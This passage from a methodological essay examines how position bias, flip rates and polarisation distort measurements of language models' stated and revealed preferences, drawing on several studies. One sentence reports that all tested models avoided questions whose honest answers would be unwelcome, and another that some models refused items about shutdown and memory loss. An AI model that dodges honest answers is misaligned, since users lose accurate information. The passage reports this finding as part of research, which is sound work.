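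| GPT-4.1 mini, two-stage | 12.6% | 0.45 |

When Llama reasoned before answering, its imbalance almost disappeared, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 66%. Its flip rate fell by only 1.5 points (95% interval −4.6 to +1.6), a change indistinguishable from zero, and it still changed its answer on more than half of the questions. A researcher who looked only at RStd would have wrongly concluded that reasoning had removed Llama's sensitivity to order.

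In the two-stage method, the model first answers without seeing the options and then matches its answer to one of them. This lowered the flip rate but raised the imbalance for Llama, and lowered both for GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest imbalance of the four models when answering directly, but flipped on more than a fifth of the questions.

Hanna and Feng caution that some flips may come from the providers' systems, even at temperature 0. They made repeat calls on only 100 questions per test. RStd requires questions with correct answers, which theirs have. For preferences, the nearest equivalent to RStd is b averaged over pairs.

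Both measures need every pair in both orders. Hanna and Feng also had the model rate each option without seeing the others, so position could have no effect. RStd calculated from the questions' original order was still 3.2 for GPT-4.1 mini. This was partly because 41 questions had a correct answer such as "all of the above", which makes little sense in isolation, and 37 of these answers were in the last position. Similarly, if a preference study shows each pair in only one order and the more attractive tasks happen to come first more often, the model will pick the first slot more often, and this will look like position bias.

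### The same bias, different flip rates

Position bias can also be a term in a utility model. Ai and colleagues use such a term for the choices of their human annotators. Leaving out their allowance for ties, the model says that the odds of choosing x over y are

(v(x) / v(y)) · e^δ if x comes first, and (v(x) / v(y)) · e^(−δ) if x comes second,

where v is the strength of an option and δ is the pull toward the first slot. A negative δ means a pull toward the second. In the running example the odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. These give a strength ratio of about 3.7, which matches the underlying preference of 0.79 calculated earlier, and a δ of about 0.90.

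If the pull toward the first slot stays fixed at δ = 0.90, F still varies with the options. It is 59% for two equally strong options, 42% for the story and energy tasks, and about 3% when one option is 99 times as strong as the other. A flip rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of pairs, so a procedure that favours close pairs, such as Mazeika and colleagues', raises it.

### Four models choose among their own attributes

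*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) reports both flip rate and position bias for the preferences of four recent models. The 32 qualities it compares come from five questionnaires that psychologists use to study how people see themselves, and include honesty, pride, clarity about one's own preferences and independence from other people's judgments. Each model was told that a future update would improve one of two qualities, asked which one it should choose, and allowed to answer only with a capital letter. These are stated preferences, since no update followed.

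The 32 qualities form 496 pairs. Yazan presented each pair to four models in both orders, under each of eight versions of the question, which gave 31,744 answers. The versions differed in whether improving one quality would reduce the other, whether the update was for the model itself or for another AI assistant, and whether the model or its developers should choose. Reasoning was off in every call. If the two orders gave different winners, he scored the pair as a tie, worth half a win to each quality.

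| Model | Position bias | Flip rate | Flips toward the favoured slot | Flips toward the other slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 | 18.8% | 13% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 | 19.8% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.36 | 43.8% | 40% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.45 | 46.2% | 46% | under 1% |

The position bias and flip rate figures come from Yazan. He describes the bias as 0 when an option's position makes no difference and 1 when a model always picks the option in the same position. The last two columns follow from his figures if the bias is the absolute value of f1 − f2, which fits his description.

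On this reading, nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's flips went toward one slot, as did about nine in ten of Qwen's. Random variation between calls would produce flips in both directions, so it can explain very little of Claude Sonnet 5's rate. GPT-5.6 Terra's flips were more evenly divided, about two to one, so random variation or slot effects that differ from pair to pair could explain more of its rate.

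GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma, which Yazan describes as close to order-invariant, were less affected by order than the other two models, but swapping the options still changed the winner in about 19% of pairs. A model with no order effect would have the same flip rate if it picked its preferred quality about 89% of the time. With only one answer per order, the data can't show how many of the flips come from this kind of random variation. The gap between the two groups of models is still clear, because the standard error of a flip rate is only about two percentage points even for the 496 pairs of a single version of the question.

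The flips also limit what we can conclude from the ranking. Averaged over the four models, honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons in the basic version of the question and pride won 9.7%. A tie pulls both scores toward 50%, as Yazan notes, so a model that flips often will seem to have milder preferences. Honesty scored 50.0% with Qwen, which could mean that it won half of its comparisons in both orders, or that it won all of them in one order and lost all of them in the other.

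A quality's score can limit how often its comparisons flipped. Claude Sonnet 5 gave pride a score of 17.7%. Since each flip counts as a tie and adds half a win, at most 35% of pride's comparisons can have flipped, well below the model's overall rate of 46%. The model must have flipped more often when comparing other qualities, so the overall rate can't be applied to every comparison.

Yazan found that the ranking changed little between versions of the question. Of 384 tests for a shift in a quality's score, 26 were significant after correction. This is weaker evidence of stability for the two models that flip often, because ties make their scores less precise, which makes real shifts harder to detect.

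### Separating the slot from the label

Yazan's prompt always labelled the first option A, so we can't tell from his flip rates whether Claude Sonnet 5 favours a position or a letter.

To separate the two, a researcher needs four prompts per pair, with x in the first or second slot and with the label A or B. Suppose the model picks x with these probabilities:

| | x has label A | x has label B |
|---|---|---|
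| x comes first | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| x comes second | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The slot effect is the difference between the row averages, 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20. The label effect is the difference between the column averages, 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. An ordinary swap compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one, which gives the sum of the two effects, 0.30. If the model instead leaned toward the first slot and the letter B, the effects would oppose each other, and an ordinary swap would show only the difference between them.

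Position alone can cause flips, even when the options have no labels. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) examined Laya, a small model that doesn't generate text. It reads a question with all its options and scores each option directly, without letters. Khan and L presented 951 questions with three, five or twelve options in several orders, and Laya changed its answer in at least one order on 25.8% of the questions. According to a comment in Laya's code, five identical options received scores spread over 3.59 points. In a choice between two options at temperature 1, a gap of that size would mean picking one of them 97% of the time. After Khan and L retrained the model with a layout that gives every option the same position, the flip rate was 0.5%. Laya works very differently from a chatbot, so the size of its position effect is weak evidence about the size of a chatbot's.

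### A slot signal and a task signal inside Gemma

Gilg and colleagues addressed the same separation from inside a model, Gemma-3-27B. They copied the activations of the token that closes the user's message, meaning the numbers that each layer computes for that token, from one prompt (the donor) into another with the tasks reversed (the recipient).

The experiment used pairs drawn from 100 tasks, with five trials per order. Replacing the activations at all layers switched the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. The 84% reported earlier comes from a smaller follow-up on 200 prompts, which varied what the donor and recipient had in common. Replacing one layer at a time almost never switched the choice up to layer 24, but switched it more than half the time from layer 28 to layer 34. At layer 35 the effect was nearly gone. By then, the later part of the computation had apparently already read the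 choice from this token.

When the recipient contained two unrelated tasks, 31% remained, which Gilg and colleagues interpret as a positional signal, "pick whatever sits in slot X". They attribute the other 53 points to a signal about the task itself, which works only when the preferred task is present.

The second part of this interpretation has a problem. If Gemma chooses the story task in both orders, pasted activations that meant only "pick the story task" would not change the recipient's choice. To make it switch to the energy task, the activations must carry information about the slot the story task occupied in the donor. A signal for the task alone could cause a switch only in pairs where Gemma chose different tasks in the two orders. Some of the 53 points may therefore reflect a slot signal that is stronger when the recipient contains the same tasks as the donor. Gilg and colleagues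 call the evidence tentative.

A slot signal of this kind can also occur without position bias. A model that firmly prefers the story task still has to locate that task before it can answer "A" or "B", so its activations will indicate the first slot in one order and the second in the other. Such a model has a strong slot signal and a flip rate of zero. Flips occur when the model picks the same slot in both orders.

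## What a flip means: indifference or distorted choice

A model that picks the first slot in both orders may have no preference, or it may have a preference that the slot outweighs. A researcher can't tell which from the flip rate. Recording the pair as a tie is right if the model has no preference, but if the slot outweighs a preference, the tie is a measurement error and the model has picked its less preferred option in one of the two orders.

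### Two explanations of the same flip

Mazeika and colleagues defend the indifference reading in an appendix to their paper. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A forced-choice prompt has no answer for "no preference", so a model that has none must still pick a letter.
2. Such a model falls back on a fixed answer, for example always "A".
3. It therefore flips only on pairs where it has no preference.
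4. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 50:50, which correctly describes indifference.

The distortion reading starts from a different assumption:

1. The model prefers one of the options, perhaps only weakly.
2. The favoured slot adds something to the score of whichever option is in it.
3. If this addition is larger than the gap between the options, the model picks the favoured slot in both orders.
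4. The model therefore picks the less preferred option in one of the orders, and the 50:50 average hides a preference.

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives an example in which two options are worth 5 and 5.1, and the favoured slot adds 0.2. The weaker option scores 5.2 in that slot and beats the better one.

Under both readings, a model doesn't flip when it strongly prefers one option. The readings differ on how strong a preference must be to prevent a flip, and on whether the model has any preference between the options in pairs that do flip.

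### The case for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues looked at pairs where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not clearly favour one option across both orders. On these pairs, GPT-4o often leaned toward "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward "B". Each model leaned the same way on nearly all of its uncertain pairs. Either a fixed fallback answer or a constant pull toward one letter would produce this pattern.

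Mazeika and colleagues also compared utility models fitted with and without averaging over the two option orders. Averaging made the fitted scores markedly better at predicting held-out choices for many language models, which the researchers call strong evidence for indifference. But averaging also cancels much of any position bias that distorts real preferences, so the predictions should improve whether flips reflect indifference or distorted choice.

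Their most direct evidence is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the sum was $3,000, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Its choices depended on the sum, so answering "A" in both orders at $3,000 did not mean that it ignored the options.

Critics of the paper objected that in several cases the order determined the answer more than the options did, which suggests that the preferences are weak or that an answering habit outweighs them. Defenders replied that order is just one more source of the variation that a Thurstonian model already allows for. That defence works for the broad ranking but is weaker for the size of a preference, because the model's variance represents random noise, whereas a pull towards one position favours a predictable option in each prompt. Pooling the two orders can make a modest preference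 combined with a strong pull look just like no preference.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the value of lives from 11 countries, in both directions, on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, in a pattern similar to the one Mazeika and colleagues had found.

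This supports the premise that a forced choice can make a model pick a side when it would otherwise call the options equal. However, Khan and colleagues averaged over both directions, so a fixed fallback answer should have cancelled out and left every country with the same score. The scores still differed, which suggests that the forced choices contained some real lean, although part of the difference may be noise because there were only three repeats. GPT-4o may also have learned to answer "no preference" to questions about the worth of human lives.

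*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) presented language-model judges with two identical texts in both orders and let them call a tie, which they did every time. But when one text displayed citations and the other didn't, some judges' verdicts varied with the order. The judges could have called a tie if they were indifferent, so a fallback answer is a poor explanation for these order effects. Identical texts are an easy control, though, since a judge only has to notice that they are the same.

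### How a weaker option can win

Yin and colleagues tested whether order only breaks ties or can also reverse a preference. Their main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, which were small even then and are now old. The models had to choose the better of two colours for a child's room, or the stronger of two job candidates based on their résumés. The colours and résumés each came in four quality tiers, and the résumés covered four professions. The models answered with the name of the colour or candidate, so a preference for the letter "A" could not affect the results.

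The study sorts pairs into three classes by comparing the answers at temperature 0 with those at temperature 1.

| Class | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, both orders combined |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option in both orders | Not needed for the classification |
| Fragile | Same slot in both orders | One option wins more often |
| Indifferent | Same slot in both orders | Each option wins half the time |

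When a model's pull toward one slot exceeds the gap between the options, it always picks that slot at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the preferred option still wins slightly more than half the time across the two orders. With scores of 5 and 5.1 and a slot pull of 0.2, it would win about 52.5% of the time. Telling that apart from 50% takes roughly 1,600 answers.

Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither option won consistently. They asked about each of 12 colour pairs 300 times in each order and found a statistically significant preference in eight. Their p-values match one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would leave seven. Of 12 résumé pairs, five showed a significant preference. By the study's definitions, the pairs with a significant preference are fragile, so the model picks a strictly inferior option in one of the two orders at temperature 0.

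Claude 3 Haiku's largest preference among the colour pairs was for pale linen, which it picked over oyster 64% of the time. In an earlier set of answers, the model picked whichever colour came second 80% of the time. Together, these figures imply that it picked pale linen about 94% of the time when pale linen came second but only about 34% of the time when pale linen came first, so oyster won about two thirds of the comparisons in which it came second.

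The same thing happened when Claude 3 Haiku compared a man's and a woman's résumé in the second-best tier. It picked the woman in 63% of comparisons overall, in 97% when she came second, and in only 30% when she came first. A researcher who tested only with the woman first would conclude that the model favours men.

The favoured slot also changed with the quality of the options. The table shows the share of answers that picked the first colour at temperature 1, and includes a later replication with Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model from 2025.

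| Model | Ideal colours | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

This is hard to reconcile with a fixed fallback answer. If a model picks the first slot whenever it has no preference, it should do so for unattractive colours as well as attractive ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may judge options against an implicit baseline, which would boost the first of two good options and penalise the first of two bad ones.

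The study shows that order can reverse a preference, but not how often it does so in an ordinary set of pairs, because the pairs were near-ties by design. Most of the preferences were also small. Some of the colour preferences may reflect a model's tendency to write one colour name more often than another, whatever the question.

The "indifferent" class may also include fragile pairs, in which the slot pull was too strong for a preference to show. Seven of the 12 résumé pairs showed no significant preference, but for four of these, the model had picked the same slot at least 99% of the time in the main experiment. When the slot decides nearly every answer, each option wins about half the time, whether or not the model has a preference.

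A choice can be distorted without any change in the underlying evaluation. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for moral judgements, where a different verdict need not mean a different moral view.

### The near-tie test

To tell indifference from distorted choice, a researcher can check whether flips concentrate on pairs with similar fitted scores and whether a small improvement to one option stops the flipping.

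Flips seem to concentrate on close pairs. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026), a study of political text analysis, sorted 27,367 pairs by the probability of the chosen answer. The flip rate fell from 36.6% for pairs below 0.50 to zero for pairs above 0.95. These were judgements about texts, not preferences. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also describes judges' position bias as strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

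Flips concentrated on pairs with close scores don't by themselves show whether the model is indifferent or its choice is distorted, because a pull toward one slot also reverses close choices more easily than distant ones. Many flips on pairs with clearly different scores would be evidence against indifference, provided the scores come from other comparisons. If the researcher calculates the scores from the same answers, a pair that flips counts as 50:50, so the flip itself pulls the two scores together.

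If all of Claude Sonnet 5's flips in Yazan's study meant indifference, the model would have no preference in almost half of its choices between qualities such as honesty and pride. That is possible, but with only one answer per order, we can't tell whether the model weakly prefers one quality in some of the flipped pairs.

The improvement test is more informative. If a model is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, and prefers more money to less, it should choose $3,500 over the car in both orders. Suppose one imaginary model has an exact tie at $3,000, where it picks whichever option comes first, and is unaffected by order at any other sum. A second values money on a logarithmic scale, so that the money's score minus the car's is ln(sum/3,000), and it adds 0.5 to the score of whichever option comes first.

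| Sum offered | Model with an exact tie, temperature 0 | Model with a slot pull, temperature 0 | Model with a slot pull, share choosing money at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car in both orders | Car in both orders | 26% |
| $2,500 | Car in both orders | First slot | 46% |
| $3,000 | First slot | First slot | 50% |
| $3,500 | Money in both orders | First slot | 54% |
| $10,000 | Money in both orders | Money in both orders | 76% |

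Both models match what Mazeika and colleagues found with GPT-4o at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000. They differ at $2,500 and $3,500, where the model with a slot pull still flips. It would flip at every sum from about $1,800 to $4,900. The step from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to show how wide the range of flipping is.

A wide range would rule out exact indifference. If a model were indifferent between the car and $2,500, and also between the car and $4,500, it should be indifferent between $2,500 and $4,500, and hardly any model would be. One could still call such a model "roughly indifferent", but the 50:50 average would then hide differences that appear when the model compares the two sums directly.

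A wide range doesn't prove distortion either, because the model might not rank the car against the money at all. Mazeika and colleagues allow for such gaps in their account of preferences. Repeated answers at temperature 1 can help distinguish a gap from a slot pull. With a slot pull, the share of answers that choose the money rises steadily with the sum, whereas with a gap it should stay near 50% until the gap ends.

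The test also works for tasks, where a researcher can't add $500. Instead, the researcher writes a version of the story task that the model chooses over the original in both orders, then pairs this version with the energy task. If such small improvements repeatedly fail to stop the flipping, indifference is a poor explanation.

### What each remedy assumes and loses

In the running example, where p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.6, the usual remedies give different estimates of the preference.

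| Remedy | Estimated preference for the story task |
|---|---|
| Random order | 75% |
| Average of both orders | 75% |
| Position term in the utility model | 79% |
| Discarding pairs that flip | 93% |

Randomising the order of the options is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't measure the flip rate, and it relies on every option appearing in the favoured position about equally often. As Yin and colleagues point out, it also randomises only which option benefits, so individual choices remain as distorted as before.

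Averaging over both orders gives the correct result if every flip means indifference. If the slot overrides real preferences, averaging pulls the estimates toward 50%, more strongly when the slot effect is larger. For pale linen and oyster, the average is 64%, but the underlying preference is about 74% if the slot adds a fixed amount to the score gap. At temperature 0, averaging turns every pair that flips into an exact tie, regardless of which option the model prefers.

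A position term, like the one in Ai and colleagues' model, removes the effect of position from the scores. *DIAL* (2026) uses a separate term for each judge, in a form that goes back to Davidson and Beaver (1977). With the position effect removed, the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The researcher doesn't need to show every pair in both orders, but the order must vary enough to separate the effect of position from preferences between the options. If the story task always comes first and is only ever compared with the energy task, no calculation can separate a preference for the story task from a preference for the first position.

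A single position term can mislead because it treats the pull toward a slot as the same for every pair. GPT-4o-mini picked the first colour 98% of the time in the best tier and 21% in the worst. One term fitted to all four tiers would show a mild pull toward the first slot, but the actual pull was much stronger in some tiers and reversed in others. Separate terms for different kinds of pairs would help, but they require more data and a prior idea of which pairs differ.

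*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that, in models that rank lists of recommendations, evening out how often items from each position reached the top did not necessarily make the models' pairwise preferences stable.

Discarding flipped pairs avoids having to interpret them, but it makes the remaining preferences look stronger than they are. With one call per order in the running example, the model picks the story task twice with probability 0.54 and the energy task twice with probability 0.04. The story task therefore wins 93% of the pairs that are kept. If the model chooses at random with equal probability on some pairs, half of those are kept too, each with an apparently consistent winner. Discarding also removes weak preferences, which may matter most for ranking similar options.

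Yin and colleagues recommend repeating queries at a higher temperature, which can reveal a preference that the slot hides at temperature 0. If one option wins 60% of the time and another wins 80% against a different rival, the researcher can also tell which preference is stronger. The method assumes that answers at temperature 1 express the same preference the model has at temperature 0. It can also require many queries. Even with 600 answers per pair, the margin of error is about four percentage points, and a slot pull close to 100% still hides the preference. The method can't be used where the provider fixes the temperature.

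They also suggest using the direction of the position bias as information about the options. A strong pull toward the first slot may indicate two good options, and a strong pull toward the second may indicate two poor ones. Researchers would have to calibrate this for each model. At temperature 0, Claude 3 Haiku already favoured the second slot for the second-best tier of colours, but Llama 3 8B favoured it only for the worst tier.

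## Polarisation: how far choices lie from an even split

A model that picks the story task in 55% of trials and one that picks it in 95% have the same favourite, but the second model's preference is much stronger. Polarisation measures this strength as the distance between a choice probability and an even split. The word has no settled definition in research on language models' preferences, and this use is unrelated to political polarisation. Most authors use other names for this quantity or a similar one. Mazeika and colleagues plot the "average confidence" with which a model expresses a preference, and call larger models more "decisive". Wang and colleagues, in *AI Revealed Preferences*, measure "preference strength", and Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, report "preference concentration".

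### Defining the measure

For a pair with order-averaged choice probability m, polarisation is

P = |2m − 1|.

P is 0 at 50:50 and 1 if the model always picks the same option in both orders. In the running example, m is 0.75, so P is 0.5. For a set of pairs, the researcher takes the mean of their P values. Because each P is an absolute value, a strong preference for x in one pair doesn't cancel a strong preference for y in another.

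One alternative is the share of unanimous pairs, those on which every answer picks the same option. Another uses entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is. Puech and colleagues' preference concentration is how far the entropy falls below that of a fair coin:

K = m · ln(2m) + (1 − m) · ln(2(1 − m)).

K ranges from 0 at a 50:50 split to ln 2 (about 0.69) when the model always picks the same option. The table compares the measures for a model that ignores option order.

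| m | P | K as a share of its maximum | Chance that 4 answers are unanimous | Chance that 20 answers are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 32% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 66% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 96% | 82% |

The unanimous share falls as a researcher collects more answers, even though the model stays the same. K gives weak preferences very little weight because it grows roughly with the square of P, so P and K can rank two models differently. Suppose one model splits 75:25 on every pair, while another always picks the same option on half of the pairs and splits 50:50 on the rest. Both have a mean P of 0.5, but K is 19% of its maximum for the first and 50% for the second.

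### One order or both

A researcher can also calculate polarisation within each order and average the two results, (|2p1 − 1| + |2p2 − 1|) / 2. For a model that always picks the first slot, p1 is 1 and p2 is 0, so its within-order polarisation is 1. Averaging p1 and p2 before calculating polarisation gives an m of 0.5 and a P of 0.

The within-order figure equals P if the model leans toward the same option in both orders, as in the running example, where polarisations of 0.8 and 0.2 average to 0.5. It is higher than P if the more likely option changes with the order. In Yin and colleagues' colour experiment, Claude 3 Haiku picked pale linen over oyster about 94% of the time when pale linen came second and 34% when it came first. Its within-order polarisation on that pair is 0.60, while P is 0.28.

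Studies sometimes report within-order polarisation as repeatability. An early example is *Language Model Council* (2024), which defined a judge's "invariability" as the average share of answers that match the most common one when the same pair is repeated in the same order. With two possible answers, a share of s corresponds to a within-order polarisation of 2s − 1. Jee and Shaw use the same statistic to check film preferences, so their pass mark of 0.95 equals a within-order polarisation of 0.90. Their models reached 0.92 to 1.00, though at temperature 0.

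A study that shows each pair in one order only can't recover P from the within-order figure.

### Few answers make weak preferences look strong

A model that picks either option with equal probability has a P of 0, but a researcher who estimates P from a few answers will usually get a higher number. If k of n answers pick x, the estimate is |2k/n − 1|. This can't be negative, so a chance departure from an even split in either direction pushes the estimate above 0.

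With four answers, a coin-tosser splits 4–0 in either direction with probability 1/8, giving an estimate of 1. It splits 3–1 in either direction with probability 1/2, giving 0.5, and 2–2 with probability 3/8, giving 0. The average estimate is 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.375. For any even n, the average equals the probability of an exact tie, C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ, where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n answers.

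| True m | True P | Average estimate, 4 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The error is large for near-ties and disappears for strong preferences. With only four answers, it is hard to distinguish a 60:40 preference from an even split. Two studies that collected different numbers of answers per pair can report different polarisation for the same model.

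With a single answer, the polarisation estimate is always 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows how misleading a single answer can be. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored pairs of responses on a ten-point scale, and the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 and 0.36 points. When the same models had to pick a winner, their verdicts often flipped on questions where the score gap was close to zero.

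Reading token probabilities avoids the sampling error. A researcher who must sample can split the answers in half, use the first half to identify the favourite option, and use the second half to measure how often that option wins. A model that chooses at random then scores zero on average. If the first half gives the wrong favourite, the estimate understates the polarisation. At the least, a study can report what a model choosing at random would score with the same number of answers.

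### A scale that stops at 0.9

Correcting for small samples can distort strong preferences instead. Puech and colleagues built a benchmark for systems that adapt to a user's taste. In it, the language model gpt-6-luna plays a student described in a short profile and picks the better of two tutors' answers. They present each pair in both orders and with both assignments of the labels A and B, which makes four prompts, and they sample four answers to each. For a prompt on which n(A) of the four answers are "A", they calculate

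log-odds = ln( (n(A) + ½) / (4 − n(A) + ½) ).

Adding half an answer to each side's count keeps the log-odds finite when the answers are unanimous. The signs are then aligned so that positive values favour the same tutor, and the average of the four log-odds is converted back to a probability.

Four out of four gives odds of 4.5 to 0.5, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9. Three out of four gives 0.7. No pair can score above 0.9, so P can't exceed 0.8. This cap affects much of the data, since all 16 answers favoured the same tutor in 38–41% of pairs. A model that picks one option with probability 0.99 gives 16 identical answers 85% of the time, and one that picks it with probability 0.9 does so 19% of the time. When all 16 answers agree, the benchmark records 0.9 for either model.

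The cap also affects how to interpret the average. Puech and colleagues report a mean preference concentration of about 0.23. That is a third of the theoretical maximum of 0.69, but more than 60% of the 0.37 that their scale allows. Taking 20 answers per prompt would raise the cap from 0.9 to about 0.98.

### What else moves the figure

Temperature changes polarisation without changing the model's scores for the tasks. Lowering it from 1 to T raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T. If a model that ignores order favours the story task by 3 to 1 at temperature 1, the odds become 9 to 1 at 0.5 and 81 to 1 at 0.25. P rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and then to 0.98.

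Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also raise polarisation without changing the ranking. If it doubles every score gap, the effect is the same as halving the temperature. Puech and colleagues sampled answers instead of reading token probabilities, partly because those probabilities may not be calibrated after post-training. But sampled answers follow the same probabilities, so sampling doesn't remove any polarisation that post-training adds.

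The gap between two scores has no natural unit, so choices between two fixed tasks can't show whether a model has a stronger preference or just a sharper output. Trade-offs help separate the two. Suppose a model prefers the story task until the story has to be 800 words long, when it splits evenly between the tasks. Doubling every score gap makes its choices more extreme on both sides of 800 words, but the even split stays at 800.

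Polarisation also depends on how refusals are counted. Suppose a model receives a harmful and a harmless task ten times, picks the harmless one three times and the harmful one once, and refuses six times. Dropping the refusals gives m = 0.75 and P = 0.5. Counting each refusal as half a choice for each task gives P = 0.2, and counting it as a choice against the harmful task gives P = 0.8. Dropping refusals also leaves fewer answers per pair, which inflates the estimate of P for near-ties.

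This problem is more common in some models than in others. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) tested eight models on outcomes such as shutdown and memory loss. Most of the answers that couldn't be scored came from three models, including Claude, and the main analysis excluded all three. A comparison of polarisation across the remaining five therefore leaves out the models that refuse most.

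The choice of pairs can matter more than any of these factors. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, corrected models' choices for position and compared three kinds of menu. The average log-odds were 6.1 when one option dominated the other, 4.2 when the choice involved a trade-off, and 1.8 when the two options had equal utility by design. A single pair with these log-odds would have a P of about 0.996, 0.97 and 0.72, respectively. Position decided none of the choices on the first kind of menu, 14% on the second and 42% on the third. A researcher can therefore raise or lower the average for the same model by changing the mix of menus. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, which selects close pairs more often, should produce lower polarisation than random pairs.

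### Twenty models that had to do the task they chose

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at temperature 1. Each model wrote its choice on the first line and then did the task it had chosen. In one experiment, it chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, drawn from a set of 200 in ten categories. In the third, it chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection that covers 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the GDPval replies after 300 tokens to save money, but the models could not have known this when they chose.

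Many of the preferences were strong. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically more than 600 Elo points. A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, so a 600-point gap corresponds to a 97% win rate, or a P of 0.94. The favourite category was usually "leisure" questions, which the researchers had written to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything. All the models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They also picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones.

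To measure strength, Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term, α, for the pull toward the first slot. They then removed α from the predicted probabilities and calculated

S = the mean of |p̂ − 0.5| over all the pairs shown,

where p̂ is the fitted probability that one option beats the other. S runs from 0 to 0.5, so 2S is on the same scale as P.

The position term was necessary because α was large for many models and changed between experiments. The table shows how often some of these models, given their fitted α, would pick the favoured slot if the two options were equally attractive.

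| Model | Questions | GDPval tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% first | over 99% first |
| Mistral Large | 80% second | 98% first |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% second | 98% second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% second | 76% first |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% second | 61% second |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% second | 52% first |

Models that reasoned before answering had a much smaller average bias (94 Elo points on questions and 101 on GDPval tasks) than models that didn't (230 and 417). Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider both options more fully.

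They measured coherence by counting intransitive cycles, in which a model picks x over y and y over z, but z over x. Among all sets of three options with every comparison available, they calculated the share in which the model's actual choices formed a cycle.

More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Capability, measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of benchmark results), had a correlation with preference strength of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for GDPval tasks, and a correlation with the cycle rate on questions of −0.67. The correlations had the same signs for six other measures, including release date. Mazeika and colleagues had found both trends in stated preferences, and this study extends them to choices that the models had to carry out.

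But the two trends are partly the same finding. If a model has a perfectly consistent ranking but picks the better option in each pair only with probability p, three options form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). That is 25% for a model that chooses at random (p = 0.5), 16% at p = 0.8, 9% at 0.9 and 1% at 0.99. Stronger preferences alone therefore reduce the number of cycles, even if the underlying ranking is no more consistent. The documentation of PrefGraph, a program for analysing choices, likewise warns that a stable 80:20 preference breaks the rules of consistent choice merely because the model sometimes draws the less likely answer. To isolate coherence, one would compare the observed number of cycles with the number that the fitted probabilities predict.

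Position bias adds cycles too, because the count uses the raw choices. With the order randomised, a model that always picks the first slot produces cycles in a quarter of triplets. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong bias, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60 on questions. On GDPval tasks it was −0.25 among the remaining 13 models, which is indistinguishable from zero. They prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider intransitive choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable as a description of behaviour, but the GDPval results give little evidence that more capable models have better-ordered preferences once position bias is set aside.

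The level of S also has to be compared with what chance would produce. Each question was paired with only nine others, one from each of the other categories, so chance wins and losses spread the fitted scores apart. By a rough calculation, a model that chose at random on every pair would have an S of about 0.15, or 0.3 on the scale of P. All the models were given the same pairs, so this affects the level of S more than the trend across models. Post-training could contribute to the trend by making outputs sharper, and a correlation across 20 models can't separate that effect from stronger preferences.

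### What strong choices are evidence of

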